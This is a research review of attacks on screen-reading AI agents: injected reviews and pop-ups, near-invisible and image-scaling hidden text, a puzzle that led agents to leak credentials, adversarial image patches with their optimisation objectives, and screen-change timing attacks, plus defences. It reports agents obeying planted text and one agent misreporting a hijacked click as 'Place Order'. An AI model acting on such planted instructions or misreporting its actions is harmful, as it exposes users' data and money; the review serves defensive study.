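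Across these studies, attacks tend to work better when they fit the user's task. When Cao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reply to some emails, it attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases, compared with 16.7% when they asked it to summarise the emails. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so one more doesn't stand out. Similarly, in WASP, Claude 3.7 started on the attacker's task in 50% of cases, but in 32% when the attacker did not know what the user had asked for.

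Attackers can also divert an agent more often by hiding their goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began following the planted text in 86% of WASP cases when the text offered only a plausible detour and the real goal was in the link's address. The rate was 31% when the text stated the goal openly. Hiding the goal did not lead to more completed attacks against this agent, possibly because a screenshot may not show all of a long address. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues later hid the harmful destination behind an ordinary-looking button, so the agent had nothing suspicious to read before it clicked.

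Newer models' resistance also varies by model and by benchmark. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026) found that planted text diverted six frontier models in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. In VPI-Bench, however, GPT-5 attempted the attacker's task on every Amazon, Booking.com and BBC page.

### Reviews and comments on phones

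Guo and colleagues limited the attacker to places where users already post, such as reviews, comments, messages and photo captions, because an ordinary user of a phone app cannot open a pop-up on someone else's screen. Their software found these places in 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. It wrote text to suit each place, and an image model drew the text in the app's own style. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots covering 11 attacker goals, from tapping a link to ending the task early. In each test, an agent received one screenshot and one harmless request, and the attack succeeded if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted.

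Attacks succeeded against all five agents, at rates from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The model mattered much less than the attacker's goal. Requests to wait worked on GPT-4o-mini in 88% of cases. Attempts to trigger a back gesture or a long press were among the least successful, probably because a comment rarely gives a reason to do either. Attacks also succeeded more often in apps that fill the screen with posts and reviews, with an average of 43% on Amazon against 20% on TikTok.

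Surprisingly, how realistic a screenshot looked did not predict how many agents it fooled. Guo and colleagues had an AI judge rate how genuine 200 of the screenshots looked, and the correlation between these ratings and the share of agents each screenshot fooled was −0.03, effectively zero. A filter that rejects doctored-looking screens would therefore be no more likely to catch the most effective attacks than the others. A small VLM they tried as a filter missed 41% of the attacks and rejected 36.5% of the clean screenshots.

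Wording seemed to matter more than appearance. When a fixed template replaced the tailored text, the attack success rate fell by 12 points on one agent and 14 on another, though the two versions used different samples.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears. The judge scored images more than a point higher than people did on a five-point scale, and its rankings agreed only loosely with theirs. The software had also discarded the worst-looking images, which left less variation in which to detect a correlation. The success rates are also hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues did not report how the agents did on the unaltered screenshots. Some "successes" may therefore be ordinary mistakes, such as waiting for no reason. A test of one action also cannot show whether an agent would have recovered on the next screen.

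### Text that a model can read and people cannot

A person watching the screen would notice most of these pop-ups and comments. In 2025, security researchers described two ways to hide the text from people while leaving it readable to a model.

One simple way to redirect an agent is to print text in almost the same colour as its background. The browser company Brave found that this worked on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. When a user took a screenshot of a web page and asked about it, Comet treated the faint text in the screenshot as a command. Search Engine Journal reports that Comet appeared to extract the words with optical character recognition, which converts images of text into text. Brave had to infer this from the browser's behaviour because Comet's code is not public.

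Faint text works because a difference too small for people to see is still present in the image data. If white is 255 and black is 0, letters with a value of 250 almost vanish on a white page, but every pixel in them still differs from the background by 5. As Olejnik points out, the page needs no malicious code. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes a warning from Brave that someone signed in to a bank could lose money just by having a browser agent summarise a Reddit post.

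Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a stranger method, in which the text does not appear until software shrinks the image for the model. Suppose the software turns each 4 × 4 block of pixels into a single pixel. Some versions of a common method, bilinear interpolation, calculate the new pixel from only the four pixels in the middle of the block. An attacker can make those four black and the other twelve white. The average brightness of the block is then:

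(12 × 255 + 4 × 0) / 16 ≈ 191

From a normal distance, a person sees something close to light grey, but the shrunken pixel is completely black. If the attacker does this wherever a letter should be and fills the rest with plain grey, black text on a grey background appears only in the small version. Real attacks make subtler changes. According to a talk announcement on AI Tinkerers by one of the researchers, they choose the changes with a least-squares calculation, and the image must suit the particular shrinking method. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the finished image gives the model ordinary words to read.

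Trail of Bits used such an image to extract a user's data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. SecurityWeek lists Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and the AI product Genspark among the other affected products, and notes that command-line users may never see the shrunken image. Showing users the image the model receives would reveal what the full-size version hides.

The attack Trail of Bits describes begins when a user sends an image to an AI system. An image in a web page would be harder to prepare, because the browser may resize it before the agent's software shrinks the screenshot, and the attacker would have to predict both steps.

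### A game that ended with stolen credentials

In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an attack that used instructions plainly visible on the page. It called the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into a false reality.

The user opened a malicious page and asked the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle accepted only wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. After the agent learned this rule, the next step required it to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the user was already signed in, and the text box contained login credentials. The agent copied them, passed them to the attacker and finished the puzzle.

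LayerX says this worked on all six products it tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The credentials were in a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test.

LayerX argues that an agent stops applying real-world rules once it believes it is in a game. Its test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the agent copied the text because the user had asked it to win and copying was a step towards winning. The harmful action would then have fitted the task, just as sending an extra message fits replying to email. LayerX doesn't report a test with the same redirect but correct sums, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. It also doesn't give the number of attempts on each product, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

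LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas after a report in October 2025, that Perplexity closed its report without acting, and that the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. It notified Anthropic in January 2026 and says the company's attempted patch failed. Mascellino (2026) reports LayerX's account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and had asked the vendors for comment. LayerX has a commercial interest in showing that AI browsers need outside protection. It also sent most of its reports about eight months before publication, so the results may not apply to the versions in use by then.

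Trail of Bits audited Comet and found four injection techniques that could extract a user's private Gmail data. The injected content included fake security checks, fake system instructions and fake user requests, none of which relied on convincing the agent that it was playing a game.

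## Can image changes that people do not notice steer an agent?

Image changes that people do not notice can steer an agent when the attacker has a copy of its model. In tests on open models, small changes to the pixels of one product photo or advertisement made agents click the attacker's item or run the attacker's command. Similar changes often alter how leading closed models describe a picture, but they worked about one time in ten in the few tests that measured a closed model's choice of action from a screenshot.

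These changes are adversarial perturbations, which work without any hidden words.

### What the attacker computes

Suppose a seller controls one photo on a shopping page. The photo is a list of colour values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The seller looks for a change d that solves this problem:

maximise log p(y | S(x + d), q), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the list of colour values in the original photo, and d is the list of changes the seller makes, with dᵢ added to the i-th value. The largest change allowed to any value is ε. S(x + d) is the screenshot containing the altered photo, and q is all the text the model receives, including the user's request. The target y is the output the seller wants, such as a click on the seller's lamp, and p is the probability that the model produces it. Taking the logarithm makes the calculation easier without changing which d is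 best.

Researchers often set ε to 16, so a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 112 to 144. A white-box attacker usually finds d by projected gradient descent. The attacker uses the gradient to move every colour value a small step in the direction that makes y more likely, brings any that have passed the limit back to it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A 300 × 300-pixel photo has 270,000 colour values. If each change moved a score inside the model by 0.0001 in the attacker's favour, and the effects added up, the score would move by 27. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, since about half the changes would move the score the wrong way.

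### Why a change that works on one screen can fail on the next

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked a Windows agent built on Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. They altered about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post, and called the altered region a malicious image patch. The patch was meant to make the model write one of two short programs, one that overloaded the computer with junk data or one that opened a pornographic website. The agent's software ran whatever program the model wrote, so the attack needed the model to reproduce all 33 or 52 tokens of the program exactly.

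Patches made for a single request and screenshot always worked on that pair. They worked 31% to 100% of the time with a different request on the same screenshot, depending on the target and on how randomly the model picked its words. They never worked on a different screenshot.

An image change made to steer an agent may fail partly because the model does not receive the picture exactly as the attacker made it. Software resizes the screenshot, which blends neighbouring pixels, and may crop it. Moving the picture by a few pixels also changes which of its pixels the vision encoder groups into each square of its grid. The rest of the page and the user's words also affect the model's output, so a change that works in one context may fail in another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of position in *AgentHijack*. Their patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position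 they had made it for, and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions.

Attackers can allow for this by optimising over many situations together:

maximise the average over t of log p(yₜ | Sₜ(x + d), qₜ), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each t is one combination of screen and request, with its own screenshot Sₜ, text qₜ and target yₜ. The attacker must now find a single d that works across all of them, which takes more optimisation steps. Aichberger and colleagues used 12 requests and 12 screenshots for each setting and needed between 20,000 and 28,000 steps, up from at most 3,000. The resulting patches worked on new requests and screenshots every time when the model always output its most likely token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled more randomly.

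The patches also remained partly effective after a change in the agent's screen parser, the software that finds and labels buttons before the model sees them. Success then ranged from 40% to 98% when the model always chose the most likely next token. In another test, the agent first had to open a browser and find the social media site. Once it arrived, the patches worked on 42% or 67% of attempts with new screenshots, depending on the target.

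### Attacking the components around the model

An agent may rely on open components even when its model's internals are secret. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024; conference version 2025), Wu, Shah and colleagues showed how an attacker can use those components. They built 200 adversarial tasks on VisualWebArena, a test environment with working copies of a classified ads site, a forum and a shop. The attacker was an ordinary user who could alter one image, covering less than 5% of the screenshot. Some attacks aimed to make the agent get a fact wrong, such as a colour or price, and others aimed to make it take an action, such as adding an item to the basket.

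Many agents at the time used a captioner, a small model that describes each picture in words for the main model. The captioner was open, so the attacker could compute a change to an image that made the captioner write almost any sentence. In the test with GPT-4o, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4V. Writing the text directly into a listing, without altering an image, worked on GPT-4o in 40% of tasks.

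Without an open captioner, the attacker needs the change to transfer, meaning that a change computed on one model also works on another. Wu and colleagues used CLIP models as substitutes. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The attacker maximises

Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + d), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + d), Tᵢ(z⁻))]

under the same limit on d. Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The description z is what the attacker wants the picture to resemble, such as "a red chair", and z⁻ is one to move away from. The sum runs over four CLIP models, because a change that fools several encoders is more likely to fool an unknown one. With all four, 71% of the altered images made GPT-4V give the attacker's description. With only one, the figure was between 9% and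 31%.

The effect weakened as the picture became a smaller part of the agent's input. When GPT-4o captioned each image separately before acting, 38% of its captions were adversarial and 19% of the attacks succeeded. When it saw only the screenshot, 10% succeeded. In a simplified test, success ranged from 13% for a small picture with text describing the original to 55% for a large picture without such text. This suggests that phone apps may be more exposed than busy web pages, because a photo can fill much of a phone's screen.

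### Asking the agent to check its work

Wu and colleagues also studied how an attack spreads through an agent by drawing the agent as a graph, in which each component is a node and each arrow carries one component's output to another. An arrow's weight is the highest success rate the attack could reach if everything downstream acted on the information the arrow carries and the attacker interfered no further. In the captioner attack on an agent with GPT-4o as its main model, the weight was 0.92 on the arrow from the captioner to GPT-4o and 0.31 on the arrow leaving GPT-4o, so GPT-4o had blocked about two thirds of the adversarial captions.

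The graph helps predict what happens when developers add a component. One common addition is reflection, in which an evaluator reviews the agent's attempt and can send it back with advice for another try. Another is tree search, in which the model proposes several actions and a second component, the value function, scores them.

| Agent using GPT-4o and a captioner | Attacker reaches only the main model | Attacker reaches both components | Attacker reaches only the added component |
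|---|---|---|---|
| No added component | 31% | – | – |
| Reflection | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Tree search | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An evaluator with a clean view rejected some hijacked attempts. But when the evaluator also received the adversarial caption, it accepted more of them, and it sometimes rejected a correct attempt and gave advice that served the attacker. Tree search failed in a similar way because the value function gave high scores to the actions the attacker wanted.

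So reflection and search helped only when the attacker could not reach the component doing the checking. The higher figures are more realistic, because an evaluator usually has to look at the same pages as the agent. But the increases are modest, at five and seven percentage points, or 10 and 14 of the 200 tasks.

### From the model's output to a real effect

An attack causes harm only if the agent's software accepts the model's output as an action and the action works. Liu and colleagues measured these steps separately in September 2026. They tested five open models on 120 cases each, one for each combination of 15 attacker goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks. The goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a service. The patch measured 700 × 500 pixels, and each colour value could change by up to about 32, twice the usual limit.

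Three rates measure the attack's success at different points. The text rate is the share of cases in which the model's output contained the attacker's full target text. The action rate is the share in which the software recognised the output as the intended action. The end-to-end rate is the share in which the machine ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model | Text rate | Action rate | End-to-end rate |
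|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Across all models, the target text appeared in 507 cases, became an action in 282 and had its intended effect in 122. Some outputs were malformed commands or explanations that the software could not run. In other cases, the agent typed into the wrong window, kept inspecting the page or went back to the user's task. UI-TARS produced the target text every time but never caused the intended effect, so a test that measured only its output would have greatly overstated the danger.

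As in WASP, these losses are mostly ordinary agent failures, so they may shrink as agents improve. The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen3.5-4B alone accounts for 67 of the 122 end-to-end successes.

The gap between the text and action rates is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues describe the text rate as an offline measurement in one place and an online one elsewhere. If it was offline, some of the drop comes from the browser displaying the patch slightly differently rather than from the software rejecting the output. The test also made one step easier for the attacker, because all four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal.

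In one successful case, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to a folder the attacker had chosen and then continued installing the program the user had asked for, so the finished task would not have revealed the attack.

### Changing which item an agent clicks

An attacker who only wants an agent to click on a product does not need it to do anything unusual. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WebMirage, an attack with this goal that targets browser-use agents that choose from a labelled list of page elements. The label on the attacker's item can change between visits, for example from 3 to 7, so an image that always makes the model answer "3" will often make the agent select someone else's product.

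WebMirage builds many versions of the page, moving the attacker's photo between positions and changing the products around it. For each version, it uses the item's current label as the target. It also analyses the agent's code to find which words of the model's output determine the click. The attacker only needs to control those words, because the agent discards the rest, such as the model's explanation. Targeting only those words shortened the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

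The tests used six open models and covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a simulated shop. Han and colleagues replaced the photos inside their own browser, so no real customer saw the altered versions. They included only tasks in which the agent, when not attacked, succeeded and chose an item other than the attacker's target, so each successful attack meant that the altered photo had changed the agent's choice. The best of the earlier attacks they adapted to this test succeeded 17.4% of the time.

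The 91.9% average comes from page arrangements that the attacker had used while making the image. On new arrangements, success fell by less than five percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by five to eight points for home services. The rate for home services was already lower, at 69% to 80%, perhaps because those sites show smaller photos. In a harder test that moved the photo and changed what surrounded it, the attack worked 80% of the time. The size of the permitted change to the image mattered more than the page arrangement. On shopping tasks, success was 73.2% with a limit of 8, 93.8% with 16 and 98.9% with 32.

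JPEG compression lowered the overall rate only to 75.2%, and blurring the images lowered it to 82.5%. Adding random noise as strong as the attack lowered it to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of its tasks without an attack.

In full tasks on public websites, agents selected the attacker's item 90.0% of the time and went on to complete the purchase or booking 86.9% of the time. The drop between the model's output and the completed action was far smaller than in the AgentHijack experiment. The user had already asked the agent to buy or book something, so the remaining steps were routine once it had chosen the wrong item.

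Advertisers could try something similar. *MIRAGE: Stealthy Visual Prompt Injection for Vulnerability Detection in Web Agents* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limited the attacker to a region of about 300 × 300 pixels, such as an advertising slot. This system is unrelated to the phone study of the same name by Guo and colleagues. The attack uses an image generator to redraw the advertisement slightly, then adds small changes to the darkest 30% of its pixels, where people are less likely to see them. Making one image took about an hour.

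On 163 tasks, the attack made SeeAct choose the attacker's action and page element in 70% to 97% of cases, depending on which open model SeeAct used. SeeAct is the two-stage web agent from the 2024 experiment with transparent form fields. The attack succeeded in 98.5% of cases against a browser agent running in OpenClaw. However, the attacker computed each image for a known screenshot and user request. A real advertiser would rarely know either, and Dai and colleagues report that the attack works less well when the agent uses a different screen resolution.

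To test whether people notice the images, the researchers also showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one altered by MIRAGE and one by another attack, and asked which looked malicious. Participants picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons, so its images look less suspicious than pop-ups, pasted text or full-screen noise. No pair included an unaltered page, so the test does not show that people would miss the changes. The researchers also found that patches can be visible on plain, light backgrounds.

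### How far do these results carry over to closed models?

The highest success rates all come from white-box attacks on fairly small open models. An attacker targeting Claude, GPT or Gemini has to craft the image on an open model, and it must then also work on the target.

Image changes made using open models often also alter how commercial models describe a picture. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five open models to make 1,000 pictures resemble chosen target pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16. They then asked commercial models to describe the results. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged the description similar enough to that of the target picture. The average success rate was 75.0% on six commercial models and 66.7% on five newer ones tested in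 August 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) supports this with examples that worked through the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, including an image of a panda that all three described as a dog. These are selected examples, so they do not give a success rate.

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred image changes better than small GPT-4.1 models. But *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher attack success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%). Attacks are also improving quickly. An earlier method, M-Attack, succeeded only 34.8% of the time on the six commercial models that Jia and colleagues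 tested first.

Control over actions transfers much less well, except between closely related models.

| Experiment | Made on | Tried on | What had to change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Five open models | Five recent commercial models | Description of a whole picture | 66.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Four CLIP models | GPT-4o | Agent's behaviour, from a screenshot | 10% |
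| Dai and colleagues | LLaVA | GPT-5.4 | Agent's next action | 8.4% |
| Dai and colleagues | LLaVA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent's next action | 13.2% |
| Han and colleagues | One open model | Related open models | Item clicked | 81.2–93.5% |
| Han and colleagues | One open model | Unrelated open models | Item clicked | 4.5–23.8% |

On GPT-5.4, a plain written instruction succeeded 13.5% of the time, and the MIRAGE images did worse in the same region. An attacker who does not mind being seen may therefore do better with a written instruction. In the WebMirage tests on unrelated models, the altered images made the attacker's command more likely on every model, but seldom enough to change the click.

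A description is probably an easier target than an action because the attacker only has to change the picture's general meaning, which different vision encoders represent in similar ways. An action requires exact tokens. If a model gave each token of a 33-token program a 90% chance, it would produce the whole program only about 3% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one malicious image patch for three Llama models, including the instruction-tuned 90-billion-parameter version, but it did not work reliably even on the base version of that model. The need for exact tokens may explain this.

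When a company builds an agent by adapting an open model, keeping the adapted version private may not protect it, because an attacker can prepare the image on the public original. Han and colleagues attribute the high success rates among related models to the vision encoders and image processing that these models tend to share.

For agents built on closed models, the most plausible danger is that the agent misjudges what a picture shows. If a user asks for a red chair, a seller with a blue chair only needs the agent to see it as red, and doesn't need to control the agent's exact words. Jia and colleagues show that current models can misdescribe a picture that fills their whole input. They did not test whether the same picture, shrunk to a thumbnail among competing products and accurate captions, would change what an agent buys.

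## What if the screen the agent acts on differs from the one it read?

An agent can read a screenshot correctly, choose the right button and still click the wrong thing, because the screen may change while it reasons. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) notes that most agents still base each action on what they observed before or at the start of their reasoning.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something and relies on the result later, and in between someone changes what it checked. In a classic case, a program confirms that its user may open a file with a certain name, and an attacker then makes the name point to a different file before the program opens it. An agent has the same flaw when it chooses where to click from a screenshot and the screen can change before it clicks.

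*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) demonstrates an attack on a Linux desktop. At 0 seconds, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 takes a screenshot of a checkout page. At 1 second, another program raises a small hidden window over the "Place Order" button. At about 4 seconds, the agent clicks (140, 247), where the button was in the screenshot. The click lands on the new window, which in one version is labelled as a $9,999 transfer to the attacker. The agent then reports that it clicked "Place Order". This happened in all 45 trials.

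The model's reasoning was sound, so training it to resist planted instructions would not have helped. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for web pages. Let a be the action, s₁ the page when the agent looked, and s₂ the page when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to on page s. The flaw occurs when the page has changed and:

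Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

The definition includes values because a changed value can change what the right button does. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $600 on a plane ticket. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks.

### Browsers, desktops and phones

Websites cause this problem without any attacker. Jiang and colleagues show the Forbes homepage loading an advertisement over the spot where a reader was about to click. An agent's own software can also misreport the screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it studied to tools that gave the agent nonexistent, outdated or mismatched information about the screen. One desktop agent's software always reported a display size of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to the model, whatever the real size.

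Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on purpose-built pages and five on real sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. The attacker controls only a page that the agent visits. Seven agents failed every case. The other three, which select page elements by reference instead of by coordinates, passed all five cases in which something moved or covered the target. They failed the other nine cases, most of which involved a changed price, sold-out stock or an expired code. The test counts all failures equally, although some are mild, such as reporting a share price that is a few seconds old, and others are more serious, such as buying a ticket over budget.

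On ten desktop tasks, Xu measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The table shows how often three kinds of change, each made one second after the screenshot, redirected the agent's click.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window rises over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
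| A transparent layer covers the web page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The hidden window failed against Qwen because Xu had placed it where Claude clicks, and Qwen clicks slightly lower. Xu expects that moving the window would fix this, but did not test it.

These desktop attacks require the attacker to already have a program running on the user's computer. Such a program can often do similar harm without an agent, so the high success rates overstate how much danger the agent adds.

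Android keeps apps apart and requires permission for sensitive operations, but a malicious app can use an agent to get around these protections. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a malicious app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. When a user asks the agent to do something in this app, the app displays a harmless button. While the model reasons, the malicious app brings another app to the front, with a sensitive button in the same place. The agent's tap lands on that button and triggers an operation that the malicious app has no permission to perform.

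Qian and colleagues tested six agents on 15 attacker goals, including sending a text message, installing an app and making a purchase. Two agents carried out all 15, and each of the others carried out at least ten. The average gap between reading the screen and acting ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task. Each agent's gap was steady enough that an attacker could measure it beforehand on a similar phone.

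Longer attacks exploited the agents' persistence. An agent that noticed it was in the wrong app often went back to the malicious app to resume its task, which gave the attacker another chance to attack. Restricting an agent to approved apps made it return to the malicious app more predictably.

Confirmation dialogs gave limited protection. Agents refused to confirm a file deletion in 59 of 60 trials when nothing on the previous screen explained it. When the malicious app first displayed a plausible reason for deleting files, the agents confirmed the deletion in 34 of 60 trials.

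### The visual confused deputy

A changing screen is one of several reasons an agent can be wrong about what it is clicking. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give that name to an agent that authorises an action because it has a mistaken view of the screen. They list two other causes: ordinary grounding errors and screenshots that someone has altered on their way to the model. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) had already connected the timing flaw to the confused deputy, with a case where a click meant for one element activated another.

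A grounding error becomes a security problem when the agent holds authority. In a drawing program, a misplaced click might leave a stray line. If the agent is signed in as an administrator, the same mistake could reset everyone's passwords, and the system would accept it because the account has that right. Access rules that receive only "click at (450, 320)" cannot distinguish the harmless click from the harmful one. An attack can also go unnoticed because a redirected click looks like any other miss in the logs.

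Liu, He and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the images of two buttons in a screenshot, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials". An agent that trusted the altered screenshot would click the reset button while trying to acknowledge an alert. The demonstration used a script instead of a model, and the script clicked where the researchers expected a model to click. The attack also assumes that the attacker controls the agent's software and so could press the reset button directly. Swapping the images instead produces a log in which the model appears to have made the mistake.

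The proposed defence is a separate program that checks every click before it happens. It crops the screenshot around the click and uses embeddings to compare the crop with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the model's stated reasoning with stored descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. If either comparison suggests a restricted action, the program blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

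The text comparison helps when a button's appearance doesn't show that clicking it is dangerous. In 20 test cases with plain buttons such as "Send", the text comparison caught all of the dangerous clicks and the image comparison caught none. The image comparison matters more when the model mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one, because the model's reasoning then sounds safe too.

On 260 screenshots from professional programs, the best combination blocked 87.4% of simulated misclicks and allowed 88.8% of correct clicks. If errors were independent, a task of 20 correct clicks would have about a 91% chance of being blocked at least once. Someone must also collect suitable examples for each workplace. The check covers grounding errors and some altered screenshots, but it does not test whether the screen has changed since the model read it.

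### When the agent and its owner see different screens

The screen an agent reads can also differ from the one its owner sees. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied third-party phone agents, which run on a PC and control the phone through Android's debugging connection. They identify two attack surfaces. The first is screen perception, because a screenshot can contain things a person cannot see. The second is misused channels, the debugging and messaging features these agents rely on because Android has no interface designed for agents. The researchers tried seven attacks on five agents, with a malicious app installed on the phone.

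Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read text at 2% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials. Agents also read words hidden behind a phone's rounded corners, because the screenshot is a full rectangle even though the physical display is not. On a Pixel 4, the curve hides about 77 pixels of a row 12 pixels below the top edge, enough for a short phrase. Both tests measured only whether the models read the words, not whether they obeyed them. In a third attack, agents were shown a fake login screen and entered the user's credentials in every trial.

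One of the misused channels has another timing flaw. Four of the five agents save each screenshot as a file in the phone's shared storage, and the PC collects it 50 to 500 milliseconds later. An app with access to that storage can alter the file in between, so the model receives a picture that never appeared on the screen. The attack worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of these four agents. The fifth agent, MobA, prevents it by sending the image to the PC without saving a file. Other attacks on the misused channels captured text that the agent typed or ran commands on the PC.

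Ding, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible to Humans, Triggered by Agents*, hid instructions by controlling when they appear. A finger tap registers a contact area and pressure on the screen, while a tap sent through the debugging connection registers almost no area or pressure. An app can use this difference to behave normally when a person uses it and display planted text only after an automated tap. In tests, the app recognised every automated tap and never mistook a human tap for one. Someone who tested the app by hand would therefore not see the text.

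Researchers built three test apps, for messaging, notes and smart-home control, and tried 40 planted instructions on an agent called Mobile-Agent-E with six different models. They recorded whether the agent adopted each instruction in its plan and whether it carried the instruction out.

| Model | Adopted in plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 75.0% |
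| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 95.0% | 5.0% |

As in WASP, some agents accepted the attacker's goal but were not capable enough to achieve it. Claude adopted 81.3% of the harmless-looking instructions and 8.3% of the openly harmful ones, which suggests it reacted more to their content than to their source. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

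The text is also visible to anyone watching the screen. In the example Ding and colleagues illustrate, it stayed there for 30 seconds. The trigger would fail if the agent's software reported touches with realistic area and pressure.

### Looking again before acting

The most direct remedy for a changing screen is to check the target again just before the click and cancel the action if it has changed. Xu compares the area around the click with the earlier screenshot, then the rest of the screen, then the list of open windows. The checks took less than 0.1 seconds and stopped all 180 attacks on Claude that used visible windows. They failed to stop 44 of the 45 attacks that used the transparent layer, which does not change how the screen looks.

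Jiang and colleagues instead monitor a page's code and layout while the model reasons. The monitor can catch changes that a screenshot misses, but it cannot detect a window from another program, so a desktop agent would need both checks. On a sample agent from OpenAI, the monitor cut the attack's successes from 14 to zero and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the model in its system prompt that pages may change had no measurable effect.

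About 0.13 seconds remained between the monitor's check and the click. If the model's reasoning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds, an attacker who makes one change at the best moment has a 2.6% chance (0.13 / 5) of hitting that gap. Jiang and colleagues made 1,000 real attempts with each of two timing strategies, and succeeded twice with one and three times with the other.

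False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Many sites refresh their advertisements constantly, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can stop the agent. Xu's check cancels an action if more than 0.2% of the pixels away from the target change. On a 1,920 × 1,080 screen, that is about the area of a 64 × 64-pixel icon, so a video playing elsewhere on the screen could set it off. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested a check that eliminated hijacking through outdated page elements, but it blocked 59% to 77% of the actions where the page's picture and code disagreed.

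*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) proposes software that can also interrupt the model when the screen changes and restart its reasoning from a new screenshot. This avoids wasting time on an outdated plan, although an agent on a page that changes constantly might keep restarting.

A slow check partly defeats its purpose, because the screen could change again while the check runs. Xu estimates that having a second model review the screen would take about five seconds. Qian and colleagues similarly warn that delays added for safety give the attacker more time. If a person has to approve an action, the software should therefore check the screen both before and after the approval.

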